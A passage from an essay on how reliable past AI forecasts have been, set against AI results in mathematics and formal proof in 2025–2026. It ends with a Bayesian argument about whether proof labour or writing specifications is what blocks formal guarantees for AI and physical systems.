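We could also count effort instead of years. If people and machines do nine times as much proof work in the next few years as in all of history, the same formula gives 90%. Growth of that size is plausible, because Claude's proofs about software libraries alone were 900 times as long as the first seL4 proof. However, counting effort makes sense only if more proof work would lead to a guarantee.

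### Studies of AI forecasts

A larger body of forecasts concerns human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline. They reduced each timeline to a single median date. When they left out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for non-experts'. The dates did not converge over time. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such dates contain little useful information.

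Research on expert judgement had led them to expect this. Experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, but people forecasting human-level AI had almost no feedback. This explanation suggests that forecasts about proofs deserve more trust than forecasts about guarantees. Someone who predicts that AI will prove a certain kind of theorem can check every few months which theorems a proof assistant has accepted, but nobody gets comparable feedback on whether an AI system can be guaranteed not to hurt people.

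Forecasters' credentials would not have helped much either. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, McCarthy and three other leading researchers said they thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and thought it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, but it was badly wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, though he also wrongly thought that digital computers might be near their limit.

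For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) instead read histories of the field and tracked down many predictions to see them in context. He found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial systems. This makes it harder to argue that AI researchers keep making the same mistake, although the date in the Air Force's 1983 plan for automated development also proved too early.

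Newer evidence suggests that forecasters have erred in both directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, most experts were then surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the same blog, reports that a prediction from that January about software tasks already looked clearly too conservative by early March. Anyone who had corrected for past optimism in 2021 would have made their forecasts worse.

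### How failures get into the record

Some of the most embarrassing forecasts, which people remember best, are unreliable quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to doubt the article, which also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". A 1972 survey is better evidence of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

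Collections of forecasts can be lopsided too. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The record of forecasts about automatic programming has a similar weakness, because a slogan such as "the last program" is much more quotable than a cautious research plan.

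Many other forecasts are never scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but found it difficult to learn much because many were too imprecise to judge, few gave a degree of confidence, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. It isn't obvious which way this biases the record. Balzer set no deadline, so his forecast can't be counted as late, but he also gets less credit than he would if he had written "by 2025".

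A forecaster's measured record also depends on who scores it. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. The volunteers judged 27% true and another 15% weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive because many of the predictions were specific. A review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct.

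People also change their definitions after a success. The creator of the prediction market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* admits being sure until 2022 that explaining jokes would require general intelligence. Once a machine could explain jokes, the task no longer seemed to require it. In the same way, people stopped calling compilers automatic programming and came to see them as ordinary tools.

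Failed scepticism is also common, though it gets less attention than failed optimism. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recalls that experts confidently called flight and spaceflight impossible. It also points out that people have been too optimistic, promising self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016. One forecast about formal proof was too cautious. When Hales began the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2003, he expected it to take about twenty years, but his team finished in eleven, as an essay in Boston Review notes.

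### Szegedy's superhuman mathematician

The same essay mentions a much bolder forecast, made in 2019 by Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, that a superhuman mathematician would emerge by 2029. By early 2026 he worked at Math, Inc., which sells AI for mathematics, and his deadline was shorter. In Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, he expected AI to achieve "superhuman intelligence" in mathematics that year, meaning that it would solve problems humans can't. The reporter added that this had not happened yet.

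These are some of the results from 2025 and 2026:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Three companies' systems reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| September 2025 | Math, Inc.'s system takes three weeks to finish a formal proof on which two mathematicians had led work for 18 months |
| January 2026 | Two AI systems produce a checked proof for a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1975 |
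| July 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude refute the Jacobian conjecture |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra solves ten major open problems |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

According to the Jacobian conjecture, certain functions never send two points in space to the same place if a quantity called the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. Fortune (2026) reports that the new example has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

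Szegedy's forecast for 2026 therefore came true, on a fair reading, six weeks before its deadline. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. One can object that Claude did not act alone, because Alpöge worked with it.

The 2029 forecast is harder to score because "superhuman mathematician" could mean more than solving famous problems. After Astra's results, Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* cautioned that computers still couldn't do every kind of mathematics better than people, and that some people thought them weaker at truly novel leaps. The mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune that current AI gives the "how" without the "why". The prediction market requires AI to be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists can, which is a stricter test than Szegedy's forecast for 2026. Traders at one point gave this a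 19% chance of happening before 2030, unless general AI came first. It has probably not happened yet, but Szegedy has three years left and looks much closer to right than most people expected.

The sceptics, by comparison, were too cautious. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet at 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Someone who offers those odds should be at least 75% confident of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that less than a year later he expected to lose. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, told Science News that a tool that could do the job quickly might possibly exist in five years, but Anthropic's AI did the job within the year.

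Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their standard example of an unpredictable achievement. They distinguished "grind", in which more work reliably brings success, from "insight", which needs unexpected ideas, and asked how anyone could predict when someone would solve a problem that needs insight. They still seem right that the date was hard to predict, since hardly anyone named 2026. But they thought such a problem could be solved much earlier or much later than expected, and people often remember only that it could take longer.

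### A warning, or out of date?

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues for taking past failures seriously. Since the 1950s, AI has gone through several cycles in which confident predictions and heavy investment gave way to disappointment and funding cuts. Mitchell partly blames researchers' limited understanding of intelligence, which leads them to underestimate the remaining work. People who apply this argument to guarantees can point out that the 2026 proofs mostly concern crashes and security, where specifications are unusually easy to write. Green's first programs also succeeded on the easiest cases, and those successes were a poor guide to what came next.

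Others think language models have made the old record obsolete. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes acquaintances who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He had thought it "a pretty bad bet", but it succeeded more than he could have imagined. In *Nature*, Castelvecchi (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that a year earlier people thought some "fundamental obstruction" might keep language models from going beyond their training data. One of Mitchell's own examples is now outdated. She listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots among technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year.

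Critics of the old record are right that AI systems can now find the long proofs that defeated earlier theorem provers, but this makes the record obsolete only where finding proofs was the problem. The Boston Review essay examines a popular argument that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games. The argument is invalid because it doesn't show that what is true of one game is true of another. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis a few months later anyway, so an invalid argument can still lead to a correct prediction. For the same reason that the Go argument is invalid, we can't conclude that AI will provide guarantees because it can do mathematics, or that guarantees will fail because deductive synthesis did.

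*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* imagines an AI that needs only a couple of hours to prove anything a human mathematician could have proved in ten years, in a world where relatively little other work is automated. Such an AI could verify the island grid's controller almost instantly once someone had written the theorem, but someone would still have to tell it how often the gas plant fails.

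### What would separate the explanations?

Suppose there are two possible explanations for the long failure to provide guarantees. One is that proofs took too much labour. The other is that nobody could write adequate specifications, including models of the world. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in each. It multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of how strongly each one predicts the evidence:

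new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if labour was the obstacle) / (chance of the evidence if specification was the obstacle)

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. We start with even odds between labour and specification as the obstacle to automatic programming. Decades of failure had perhaps a 90% chance of happening if the obstacle was labour, and perhaps 95% if it was specification. The odds are now 90 to 95, so our confidence in the labour explanation falls from 50% to 49%. Sixty years of failure tell us almost nothing about which explanation is right, because failure was likely under both.

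Now that proofs take little labour, guarantees about effects in the world might have a 60% chance of appearing within five years of serious work if labour was the obstacle, but only a 10% chance if specification was. Success would multiply the odds of the labour explanation by six, raising our confidence in it from 49% to about 85%. Failure would multiply those odds by 40/90, lowering our confidence to about 30%. A few years of trying under these conditions would therefore be much more informative than the previous sixty years.

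Both explanations may be right about different systems. Labour was evidently a large part of the obstacle for Anthropic's software libraries. The AI-written model of etcd didn't match its code, which suggests that specification was an obstacle there. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts would have to check that the Lean theorem was the intended one.

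There is much less evidence about physical systems, because ARIA dropped its plans for power grids before testing whether making proofs easy to produce would be enough. If a team with good proof tools spent several years on one power grid and still could not write an adequate model, that failure would be far more informative than another decade in which nobody tried.
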